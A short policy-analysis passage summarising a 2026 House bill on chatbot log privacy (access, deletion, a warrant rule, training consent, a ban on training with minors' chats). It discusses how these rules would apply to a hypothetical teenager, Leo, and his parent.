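*Reps. Foushee, Casar Introduce Legislation to Protect Children and Americans’ Privacy* (2026), the sponsors' summary from the Office of Congresswoman Valerie Foushee, lists a right for users to see and delete the chat logs a company has kept. Companies could not give police access to those logs without a warrant. They would need an adult's affirmative consent to train AI models on that adult's chats, and could not train on minors' chats at all. Individuals could sue over violations.

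The rights to see and delete logs and the warrant rule apply at every age, so a company could follow them without finding out who was a minor. It would still have to separate minors from adults to comply with the training ban and with a duty to disable harmful design features for minors.

The warrant rule would turn what is now partly company policy into law, but it would not stop a parent from giving the police a copy. The right to delete would help Leo more if he could use it himself, but the sponsors' summary does not explain whether a 14-year-old could delete a conversation against his parents' wishes. If Congress passed this bill alongside the CHATBOT Act, it would have to decide whether Leo's right to erase Monday's message outweighed his mother's right to a full record.
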